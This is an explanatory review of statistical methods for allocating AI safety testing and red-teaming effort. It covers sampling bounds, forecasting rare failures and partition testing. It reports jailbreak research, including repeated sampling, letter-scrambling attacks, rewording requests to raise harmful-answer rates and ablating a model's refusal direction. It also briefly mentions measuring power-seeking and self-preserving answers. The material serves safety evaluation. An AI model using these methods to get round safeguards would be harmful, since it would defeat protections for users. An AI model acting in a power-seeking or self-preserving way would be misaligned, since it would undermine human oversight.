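# Allocating Limited Verification and Red-Teaming Effort across a Model's Input Space

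## What is being allocated, and what counts as a good allocation?

Allocating verification effort means choosing which of a model's possible inputs to check, and how thoroughly, when nobody can check them all. A language model accepts any text that fits in its context window, and an agent built on one also reads files, web pages and the output of its own commands. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong et al., 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). Developers and outside evaluators therefore have to decide which inputs to test, which outputs a person should read, and where slower work, such as formal proof or the study of a model's internals, is worth the effort. Red teams, who attack a system on purpose to find its faults, face the same decision. Many methods for making it start with coarse tests,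 then direct the next round of effort to where the results are bad or still uncertain.

### Inputs, regions and judges

The *target model* is the model under test. Its *input space* is the set of all inputs it could receive, including system prompts (a developer's standing instructions), conversations and agent scenarios. The *operating distribution* is how often each input occurs in real use. Before release, a developer can only guess at this distribution or estimate it from a beta test, and Jones and colleagues note that beta-test data do not capture changes over time.

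A *region* is a subset of the input space that testers treat as a unit when testing a model or proving properties about it. Statisticians call it a stratum, and formal verification researchers call it a partition cell. In an aircraft simulator, a region can be a range of speeds and angles. Text has no such obvious axes, so testers group prompts by topic, by the rule the model might break in response, or by similarity.

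A *failure* is an output or action that breaks the stated requirement, and a *judge* is the person, program or model that labels an output as a failure or not. Judges sometimes mislabel outputs. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) compared their automated judge with one author's blind labels on 200 responses and found 80% agreement. The author disagreed with roughly one in five of the judge's failure labels, and the judge missed about a quarter of the responses the author labeled as failures.

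### Two layers of chance

Chance enters twice. First an input arrives, drawn from the operating distribution. Then the model samples an output for it, and the same prompt can get a refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth. The *per-prompt failure probability*, written p(x) here, is the chance that one sampled output for a fixed prompt x is a failure. Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability. If u(x) is the share of real use that prompt x takes up, then

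overall failure rate = Σ u(x) · p(x), summed over all prompts x.

A single output can give a poor estimate of p(x). In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (wording designed to get around safety training). With one output per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 outputs per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

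The average rate also hides how failures spread across prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always makes Model A fail and the rest never do, while every prompt makes Model B fail one time in 1,000. Both have an overall failure rate of 0.1%. Jones and colleagues define three quantities that tell such cases apart, or fail to:

- Worst-query risk is the largest p(x) among the prompts received. For Model A it is 100% as soon as one bad prompt arrives; for Model B it is 0.1%.
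- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose p(x) exceeds some threshold. At a threshold of 50% it is 0.1% for Model A and zero for Model B.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one output, or 1 − Π(1 − p(xᵢ)). Over 1,000 random queries it averages about 63% for both.

A tester looking for failures needs many different prompts for Model A, but for Model B the tester only has to keep sampling responses to any one prompt.

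This is the choice between breadth and repetition, and for measuring the overall rate the arithmetic favours breadth. If a tester draws M prompts at random from real use and samples N outputs for each, the variance of the measured rate is

Var[p(x)] / M + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))] / (MN).

With the total M × N fixed, the second term stays constant and the first shrinks as M grows, so it is best to sample one output for each of many prompts. Repeats are useful when the question concerns particular prompts, or when new scenarios take a lot of work to write. Many evaluations compromise between more prompts and more repeats. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, runs 213 scenarios five times each, plus 90 scenarios three times under each of three kinds of perturbation, for a total of 1,875 conversations per model.

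Broadwater and Broadwater show on real data that sampling more outputs per prompt can greatly increase the number of prompts seen to fail while barely changing the failure rate. They ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, through Qwen 2.5 7B, first with five outputs per prompt and then with 150. The failure rate went from 7.50% to 7.54%, while the number of prompts seen to fail doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Purely random false alarms by the judge that labelled the outputs seem a poor explanation for this rise, although 150 outputs give it many chances to make one. If the judge mislabelled one safe output in 1,000 at random, it would flag about 14% of prompts whose 150 outputs were all safe. In the same experiment, it flagged only 5% of all prompts for a second model, Gemma 3n E4B. Mistakes that recur on particular prompts are harder to rule out.

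### What a unit of effort costs and shows

A query to a chat model is among the cheapest units of effort. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) reports that a simulated user and an automated judge cost $0.17 for 108 conversations, excluding the target's own computing. A human evaluator would cost $540 for the same number of scenarios, at 15 minutes each and $20 an hour, and a specialist in biology or network intrusion would presumably charge more.

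Agents cost more to test because each test runs over many steps. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of a single pass over one of several agent benchmarks at between several hundred dollars and more than $2,200. The cost also depends heavily on the model being tested. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a 100-million-token simulated network attack cost the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same budget therefore covers about 70 times as many of these tests on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

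Judge calls can cost very little each and still add up. In *FutureSim* (2026), a long simulation in which agents respond to replayed world events, a run needed more than 10,000 calls to a judge model. Each call cost less than half a cent and the total was under $50, but running one of the agents cost only about $50 per run.

A query shows one output for one input. A failing output proves that a failure exists, but a pass proves almost nothing, and repeating the prompt only narrows the range of p(x) for that prompt. A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove a requirement for every input in a region at once, which no number of queries can do. Its effort is measured in computing time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how an annual contest allocates that time. Each benchmark gets at most six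 hours, which its proposer can divide into six problems of an hour or 100 problems of 3.6 minutes. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

An interpretability analysis examines the computation inside the model, often for one prompt. A common form is the attribution graph, which maps the internal features that influenced an output. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, report that labelling one graph by hand takes a researcher one to two hours, while their automated version costs about 5 to 60 cents per graph. This let them label 1,000 graphs from a small model, have a language model pick ten for people to read, and find two of interest. The analysis produces a hypothesis about mechanism, which someone still has to test. On arithmetic prompts, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture structure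 that researchers already knew about.

### Three goals

Engineers who test aircraft and cars had to separate their goals earlier. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the usual set-up. A simulator runs the system in an environment, and the tester chooses the disturbances x, such as the movements of a pedestrian. The simulation produces a trajectory f(x), and a failure is any trajectory that violates a property ψ. For two aircraft, ψ might forbid them to be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A model of the environment gives each disturbance a probability. The survey distinguishes three tasks:

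- Falsification: find any x for which f(x) violates ψ.
- Most-likely failure analysis: among all such x, find the most probable one.
- Failure probability estimation: compute the probability that f(x) violates ψ when x follows the environment model.

The second task is needed because falsification alone can find very unlikely failures. A simulated car will eventually hit a pedestrian who moves erratically enough, and the engineer may learn little from it. Corso and colleagues' survey leaves out formal verification, which means proving that no disturbance causes a failure. They say large neural networks are generally too big for it and need black-box testing, which uses only inputs and outputs. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers sampling-based failure analysis first and then formal methods.

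For language models, the corresponding goals are discovery, estimation and assurance. *Discovery* means finding failures, preferably distinct ones, and covers both falsification and the search for likely failures. To favor distinct failures, *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) groups failures into failure modes, which are recurring patterns with a shared cause. It scores a search by Σ min(nₖ, m), where nₖ is the number of failures found in mode k and m is a cap. With m = 5, thirty failures in one mode score 5, while five failures in each of three modes score 15.

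*Estimation* means measuring how often failures occur under the operating distribution. *Assurance* means bounding failures over a region, by proof or with stated confidence. Even fast discovery methods are weak at assurance. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) point out in *Part-X* that falsification tools are fast because they sample selectively, so if they find no failure within the budget, the tester does not know what to conclude.

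The goals can lead to very different allocations, as an example with invented numbers shows. Testers of a bank's support assistant have divided its input space into three regions.

| Region | Share of use | Tests | Failures | Plausible failure rate | Possible contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine account questions | 99.49% | 300 | 0 | 0% to 1% | 0 to 1 percentage point |
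| Requests to move money | 0.5% | 50 | 30 | 46% to 74% | 0.23 to 0.37 points |
| Languages nobody has tried | 0.01% | 0 | none seen | 0% to 100% | 0 to 0.01 points |

A team that wants to find more failures tests a request to move money next, because about six in ten of those fail. A team that wants to estimate the overall failure rate tests another routine question. Nearly all use is routine, so the small uncertainty about that region adds more to the uncertainty in the overall rate than the larger uncertainties about the other two. If the team starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible in each region, one more routine test reduces the expected variance of the overall rate about 17 times as much as one more money request, and over 100 times as much as a test in a new language. A team that has to show a failure rate below 5% in every region tests the untried languages next,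 because it has no bound on the failure rate there. It has already finished with routine questions, and more tests of money requests won't help because that region needs repair. *Uniform allocation*, the same number of tests for every region, suits none of the three teams particularly well.

The answers depend on the details. For example, if all thirty money failures come from the same bug, a thirty-first adds nothing to Huang and colleagues' capped score, so the discovery team should also move to the untried languages.

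Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, argue that the conflict is milder than this, because a good estimate of failure probability requires finding where the failures are, which also reveals individual failures and the most likely one. They applied the idea to a neural network that detects runways, and their method now supplements the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. But the method still needs three rules for choosing the next test, all of which use a *surrogate*, a model that takes little compute to predict the outcome of tests not yet run. One rule picks likely inputs where the surrogate is most uncertain, another picks points on the predicted edge of a failure region, and the third samples inside that region in proportion to operational likelihood. The runway problem had only two parameters,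 the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway, so a tester can run enough tests to cover them in all three ways. That seems unlikely to hold for the input space of a language model.

### The refinement loop

The bank's testers started with sensible regions. Usually testers have to find the regions as they go, and the general procedure is a loop:

1. Divide the input space coarsely, or begin with all of it as one region.
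2. Test each region, or try to bound its failures.
3. Set aside the regions that the results settle, whether as good or as bad.
4. Split the unsettled regions, or sample them more.
5. Repeat until the budget is gone or nothing is unsettled.

Part-X, the algorithm of Pedrielli and colleagues, is a complete example. It works on systems whose inputs are a list of numbers, and it needs a graded score, called robustness, that is positive when the system meets its requirement, negative when it does not, and further from zero the clearer the case. In each region the algorithm runs some tests and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a margin of error for untested points. It classifies the region as satisfying if even the pessimistic prediction stays above zero throughout, and as violating if even the optimistic one stays below zero. Any other region remains open,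 and the algorithm cuts it into equal parts along a randomly chosen dimension. Classified regions still get a small share of the tests, weighted towards those with the most predicted risk, and the algorithm reopens a region when new results contradict its label.

Two features of Part-X do not carry over easily. First, it reports the share of the input space's *volume* that violates the requirement, which can differ from the share of real use that does, because a tiny region may get most of the traffic. Second, it relies on a robustness score, which a yes-or-no judge doesn't provide, so a passing test doesn't show how close it came to failing. Each prompt's failure probability can serve as the score, but estimating it takes many samples per prompt.

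Huang and colleagues adapted the loop to language models by having another model write the test questions. One mode of their search generates questions unlike those already tried, to explore new regions. The other makes small changes to an existing question to see whether a failure recurs nearby. The search divides its budget between the two modes according to how often each has produced failures and how little each has been used. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a method from formal verification, applies the same loop to proofs. It starts from a simplified version of the system and adds detail only where a false counterexample shows it is needed.

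With a fixed number of tests, dividing the input space into more regions leaves fewer tests for each. *FailureScope* (2026), which sorts test tasks into clusters, sets three tests as the minimum for a reliable failure rate in a cluster. If a tester has 25 tests for 25 clusters, an equal split gives each cluster only one. Meeting the minimum in every cluster would take 75 tests, so the tester has to merge clusters or leave most of them without a reliable failure rate.

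## How rare a failure can plain sampling find or forecast?

Plain sampling means drawing inputs at random from the operating distribution, running the target model on each and counting the failures. If each test independently fails with probability p, all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A failure that occurs on average once in 1,000 uses therefore has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 tests.

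The same formula limits p after a clean result. If n tests have found nothing, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The boundary is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For a small failure rate p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so after n tests with no failures, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

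By the same rule, a tester needs about 3/p tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure with probability p at least once. For a one-in-a-million failure, that is 3 million tests, and a model that answers a billion queries a day would produce that failure about 1,000 times a day. A simulated user and an automated judge, at the price quoted earlier of 17 cents per 108 conversations, would cost about $4,700 for 3 million conversations, plus the target model's computing. Human evaluators at $5 per conversation would cost $15 million.

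Drug regulators require the rule of three when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule also works for subgroups, such as age groups, where n is the size of the subgroup. A tester who splits 3,000 clean tests equally among 30 regions has 100 tests in each, and can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3% in any one region.

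The limit assumes a judge that catches every failure. If the judge misses a quarter of them, as the one in Broadwater and Broadwater did, the limit rises from 3/n to 4/n, or 1 in 750 after 3,000 clean tests. The limit also assumes that the tests are independent draws from real use, which is much harder to arrange.

### More prompts or more samples?

The formula also applies to repeated sampling from one prompt, with the per-prompt failure probability p(x) in place of p. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% chance of failing at least once in 5 samples, and a 78% chance in 150 samples. This is why sampling more outputs doubled the number of failing prompts that Broadwater and Broadwater counted.

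Suppose a tester runs 3,000 tests and all of them pass. If the tests covered 3,000 random prompts once each, the overall failure rate is probably below 0.1%, though some of those prompts may still fail often. If the tests covered 30 random prompts 100 times each, each of the 30 probably fails less than 3% of the time. But nearly 10% of all prompts could fail every time, and a sample of 30 would still have a 5% chance of missing them all.

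Advice on how many samples to take per prompt can look contradictory. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three. In its tests of Llama 3.1 8B, a single output agreed with the majority label from 20 outputs per prompt 92.5% of the time, and three outputs were needed to reach 95%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) took 100 outputs per prompt at each temperature setting and warns that three or fewer understate the risk of failure.

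Both can be right, because a majority label records what the model usually does. If a prompt fails 1% of the time, its majority label is "safe", and three outputs will nearly always agree with that label. Three samples are therefore reasonable for sorting prompts by typical behaviour, but they are close to useless for finding rare failures, since they will miss this one 97% of the time.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

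Angell and colleagues sampled far more, drawing 10,000 random answers to each of 313 harmful requests. They compared these with a single greedy answer, in which the model picks the most likely next token at every step. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and those scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

| Target model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
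|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the switch to random sampling rather than from the number of samples. On the other hand, if a request gets a harmful answer one time in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 samples will include no harmful answers.

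The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on greedy answers. With small samples, Llama gives harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but the order reverses after about 1,000 samples per request. Presumably Qwen has more requests with a moderate chance of failure, and Llama has more with a tiny one. If so, Llama would be safer against people who ask once or twice, and Qwen would be safer against someone who automates many attempts.

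The judge may have wrongly flagged some of these answers as harmful, but a false-alarm rate that is the same for every model cannot explain the whole table. The judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms at that shared rate would account for at most about 18% of requests on any other model. The judge may still err more often on one model's style of answer than on another's.

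Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of judge matters by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, 100 times each, without any jailbreak. A keyword judge, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a failure, found at least one failure for every request. A fine-tuned classifier found failures for 80% of requests, and a language model with written scoring criteria found them for 50%. Some of the flagged answers were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request, and an informal reading by hand found failures for about 42% of requests. When the model answered each request only once, none of the three judges found any failures. Repeated sampling therefore seems to expose real failures, but a published count may be twice the true one if the judge is crude.

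Sampling one wording many times also tells a tester little about similar wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. By their estimate, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer to one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rose from about one in a million to 19% with rewording. On a subset of 100 requests, 100 samples of the original wording drew a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B for 11% of requests, while 100 samples of the worst rewording did so for 61%. A tester doesn't know in advance which rewording is worst, and Angell and colleagues had to make an estimate for every rewording to find out. Still, a tester with 10,000 samples per request would probably learn more by spreading them over 25 wordings than by using them all on one.

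### Forecasting the worst prompt

For very rare failures, a tester may be able to measure p(x) on a modest number of prompts and extrapolate. Jones and colleagues use m test prompts to forecast worst-query risk, the largest p(x) among a much larger number n of prompts. None of the test prompts has to produce a failure. In most of their experiments, they fix one harmful sentence per topic and use the model's token probabilities to compute how likely it is to write exactly that sentence. This takes a single pass through the model and can detect probabilities far too small to find by sampling.

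Their Gumbel-tail method has four steps:

1. Convert each p(x) into a score, ψ = −log(−log p(x)). The score rises with p(x) and can take any value, so extending a line through the scores never produces a probability above 100%.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find S, the share of test prompts that score at least that high. This is 1/m for the highest score, 2/m for the next, and so on.
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to those ten points.
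4. Set S = 1/n and solve for the score of the worst prompt in n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Then convert back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies log p by a constant. In an invented example with 1,000 test prompts, and two points instead of ten for simplicity, the tenth-worst prompt fails one time in 10,000 and the worst fails one time in 1,000. In base 10, log p goes from −4 to −3, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor again gives −2.25 for 10,000 prompts and −1.69 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore forecast to fail about 2% of the time, 20 times as often as the worst test prompt.

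The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest of many independent draws tends towards one of three types. For one of them, the Gumbel, the log of S becomes a straight line at high scores. Prompt scores are not guaranteed to follow the Gumbel. Jones and colleagues motivate the choice by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, so the evidence for it is mainly the accuracy of the forecasts.

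They tested it on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. For each forecast, they used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary prompts determine the shape of the tail.

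The Gumbel-tail forecasts missed by 1.7 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for the baseline. But about 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the 1.7 average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three powers of ten on average. In most of these errors, the forecast and actual probabilities were both tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the baseline did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are the worse mistake in a safety test because they make a model look ready for release when it isn't.

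The baseline's forecasts of behaviour frequency, the share of prompts whose p(x) exceeds a threshold, were off by 3.3 to 4.0 powers of ten, compared with about 0.8 for the Gumbel-tail method. Much of the Gumbel-tail method's error came from chance variation between test sets, since averaging the forecasts from many test sets halved it.

The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of the probability of a harmful answer, which can take many forms. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and counted those containing a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by only 0.17 powers of ten on average. In 75% of cases, they also correctly predicted when the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. But this method needs at least 100 times as many outputs as sampling one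 answer per prompt, which offsets much of the reduction in sampling that forecasting allows. A tester could generate fewer outputs by dropping prompts that look unlikely to reach the top ten.

The method also worked when nobody was trying to misuse the model. Here the inputs were 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, and the failure was choosing a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. When no test prompt had made the model favour the bad answer, the forecasts were off by 0.19 powers of ten, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller than for dangerous substances, and multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does as an agent.

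Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to allocate a red-teaming budget. A red team can have Claude 3.5 Haiku write many attack prompts or, for the same money, have the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a tenth to a hundredth as many. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 trial prompts from each model to forecast which option would yield the most effective single prompt. The forecast was right in 63% of 223 settings, against 54% for always picking the option that won more often. Where the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time. The overall gain is small, but many of the wrong choices mattered little because the two options were nearly equal. The forecasts were also slightly too high, and more so when they extrapolated further, which could bias the choice towards the cheaper model.

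### From a hundred attempts to a thousand

Jones and colleagues extrapolate to more prompts, while Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) extrapolate to more attempts on a fixed set of requests in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. Each attempt uses a new attack prompt, so the probability that an attempt succeeds, θ, depends on the request and the attack method rather than on one exact wording.

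A request survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Feng and colleagues assume that θ varies among requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. Averaging (1 − θ)ᴺ over that curve gives

share of requests still unbroken after N attempts ≈ C · N^(−α),

where C depends on α and β but not on N. The tester makes n attempts on each request, fits α to the counts, and scales the unbroken share by (n/N)^α to forecast N attempts. When the attack scrambles letters and capitals and the target is GPT-4.1-mini, α is about 0.37, so ten times as many attempts leave 10^(−0.37), or 43%, of the unbroken requests still unbroken.

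For that pair, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to forecast that 89.4% of requests would break within 1,000 attempts, and the true figure was 92.6%. A simpler method, which assumes each request's observed success rate is its true rate, predicted 77.2%. It treats any request that survived 100 attempts as unbreakable, so its forecasts tend to be too low. Across 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge, all on 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, Feng and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the simpler method.

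The Beta curve passed their statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations. Some of the other three had too many requests that almost always or almost never broke for the curve to fit. Where forecasts still missed, they were more often too low than too high. The formula also implies that every request breaks eventually, which may be false where a filter blocks a topic completely. Feng and colleagues give a version that allows for a share of unbreakable requests, but after 100 failed attempts, one can't tell a request that never breaks from one that breaks once in 100,000 attempts.

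α also explains why the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a trained attack called ADV-LLM beats letter scrambling on the first attempt, but scrambling is ahead by the fifteenth. Scrambling has an α of 0.37, compared with 0.16 for ADV-LLM, so the share of requests it has not yet broken shrinks faster. Nguyen and colleagues saw a reversal too, on Vicuna-7B. An attack that rewrites requests succeeded on 64% of them with up to 25 tries, while a science-fiction template succeeded on 32% with one try. With at most five tries each, the template succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The researchers also gave the rewriting attack fewer starting points, so the number of tries may not be the only cause.

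Extrapolation changes the best balance between the number of prompts and the number of attempts on each. One output per prompt is best for measuring the overall failure rate, but it reveals only the average θ, and the forecast depends on how θ varies between prompts. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. On the real data, with about 800 attempts in total, ten attempts on each of 80 requests gave an average error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.4 for five attempts on all 159 requests and 3.5 for 20 attempts on each of 40. With ten times as many attempts in total, the way they were divided made little difference to the error.

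### Borrowing failures from a less safe model

A developer often has a version of the target model with weaker safety training, in which the rare failure is common. Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate from such a version to the target in their post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026). Their target is Qwen 3 4B, and the less safe version is the same model with the internal direction that drives refusals removed.

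They leave the weights of both models alone and mix their logits, the raw scores that a model gives each possible next token:

mixed logits = w · (target's logits) + (1 − w) · (less safe version's logits).

The mixture is the target model at w = 1 and the less safe model at w = 0. The method samples answers at several values of w and keeps the values where the mixture complies with the harmful request less than half the time. It then fits a line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extends it to w = 1. If the mixture complies 10% of the time at w = 0.6 and 1% at w = 0.8, the forecast for the target is 0.1%.

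Pernice and Aranguri took HarmBench prompts on which the target had not complied in 100 samples, and asked which would get at least one compliant answer in 100,000. Their method separated the two groups as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many samples. The "30 times fewer" in their title therefore refers to how well the method ranks prompts, and a method can rank prompts correctly while getting every rate wrong by the same factor. The result also comes from one small model and one kind of failure.

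The method requires access to both models' logits, which usually limits it to the developer or to open-weight models. It also assumes that the log of the compliance rate falls in a straight line, which Pernice and Aranguri report only as an observation. This is partly to be expected, because mixing logits makes the log-probability of any single token linear in w, apart from a correction that keeps the probabilities summing to one. But compliance covers a huge number of possible answers, each with its own slope, so the log of the overall rate can curve. If it flattens out near the target, the forecast will be too low.

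### What breaks the forecasts

All these methods fail if the test prompts don't resemble real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often prompts drive 12 models to extreme resource consumption, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of prompt distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same source, and they tested only a change in the number of prompts. Feng and colleagues measured their 1.7-point error on a list of harmful requests, and α may change if the list does. Their forecasts don't estimate how often ordinary users will see a failure.

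Angell and colleagues tested their own forecast under easy conditions. They pooled 7,725 rewordings, estimated p(x) for a random 30%, and predicted the chance that the worst of n unseen prompts would exceed a given risk. The predictions were close. But each request had 25 rewordings, so for nearly every unseen prompt, the test set contained several rewordings of the same request. New users will bring topics that the test set doesn't cover. The formula also uses only observed values, so it assigns zero probability to any risk higher than the largest in the test set.

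A forecast can also fail on a perfectly representative test set if the set is too small to reach the tail. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains an unusual string that always makes the model fail. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of these prompts, while a deployment of 90,000 prompts will include about nine. If the test set contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and a line fitted through them can't account for the string. More samples per prompt wouldn't help. Jones and colleagues' error fell as their test sets grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts, and they suspect that the larger sets reached further into the tail. Their forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the line to hold over the six orders of magnitude from 1,000 prompts to a billion, but they have no data on that range.

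Failures are harder to forecast when people adapt their prompts to the model's answers, because those prompts are not random draws from a fixed distribution. An attacker who gets a partial answer will build on it in the next prompt, so the chance of success can rise with each attempt, and a working prompt can spread to thousands of users within a day. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the adversaries wrote all their prompts without seeing any replies. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic after release. This would catch gradual changes in how people use a model but give little warning of a new jailbreak, which may not appear in the traffic until someone is already using it.

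## When does dividing the input space into regions beat random testing?

Random testing puts most of its tests where most of the use is. A tester who suspects that failures lie in a small part of the input space can instead divide the space into regions and test each one. Software engineers call this *partition testing*, and they argued for two decades over whether it finds more failures than the same number of random tests. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the dispute to two textbooks of the late 1970s. One described random testing as probably the poorest method, and the other recommended it for a program's final tests.

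Suppose region i receives a share wᵢ of use and its inputs fail with probability pᵢ, so that the overall failure rate is p = Σ wᵢpᵢ. The chance that n random tests find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the tester instead runs nᵢ tests in each region i, the chance is

1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)^(nᵢ).

In 1984, Duran and Ntafos compared the two formulas on simulated programs with 25 or 50 regions and one test per region. Each region had a 2% chance of failing on more than 98% of its inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 4.9%. Thirty-two random tests did as well as 25 tests by region, even though these conditions seem to favour testing by region because one test nearly always reveals which kind of region it came from. Dividing the input space was therefore worthwhile only if it added less than 28% to the effort each test took.

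Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found this so counterintuitive that they reran the model with many other settings. Testing by region was always more effective, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective. They then changed the model, partly because its programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far too often for released software. In one variant, 24 of the 25 regions were "hidden", meaning random tests seldom reached them. When each hidden region had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input, testing by region was clearly better at low overall failure rates. When that chance was 0.1%, random testing was significantly better, since nearly all the tests in hidden regions were wasted. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that regions help only by directing more tests to places where failures occur.

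### The safe allocation

Much depends on how the tester allocates tests between regions. Suppose region A has 90% of use and region B has 10%, the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the tester has 1,000 tests. If all the failures are in B, the failure rate there is 1 in 1,000. If they are all in A, the rate there is 1 in 9,000.

| Allocation | Chance of finding a failure if all are in B | Chance if all are in A |
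|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Proportional to use: 900 in A, 100 in B | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Equal: 500 in each | 39% | 5.4% |
| Everything in B | 63% | 0% |

The equal split makes success four times as likely if the failures are in B, but nearly halves the chance if they are not. Proportional allocation does not depend on guessing where the failures are, and it never does worse than random testing.

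The proof is short. A random test passes with probability 1 − p, which is the average of the regions' pass rates, 1 − pᵢ, weighted by use. Under proportional allocation, nᵢ = wᵢn, so the chance that every test passes is

[Π(1 − pᵢ)^(wᵢ)]ⁿ.

The expression in brackets is the weighted geometric mean of the same pass rates. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so proportional testing is never more likely than random testing to miss every failure. The two methods are equally likely to do so only if all regions have the same failure rate.

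Any allocation that isn't proportional gives some region less than its share of the tests. If the failures are all in that region and are rare, random testing does better. Chen, Tse and Yu describe the general result that only proportional allocation is at least as good as random testing for every program, wherever its failures are. They measure a region by the number of inputs it contains. Nobody can count the prompts in a region of a language model's input space, but the algebra is the same if we measure each region by its share of use instead.

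Allocating tests in exact proportion to region size often requires fractions of a test. The same paper's simple fix is to run one test in every region, then give each further test to the region with the fewest tests relative to its size. With ten tests and regions covering 90%, 9% and 1% of the input space, the largest region gets eight tests and the others get one each.

The guarantee also covers tests that involve several inputs at once. In metamorphic testing, the tester checks a relation between outputs instead of judging each output alone. For example, a sine function should return the same value for x and x + 360°. With a language model, the tester might send the same request in two languages and check that the model refuses both or neither. Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025) proved in *PSALM* that proportional allocation does at least as well as random selection for metamorphic testing,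 whether the tester chooses the original inputs or the groups of related inputs.

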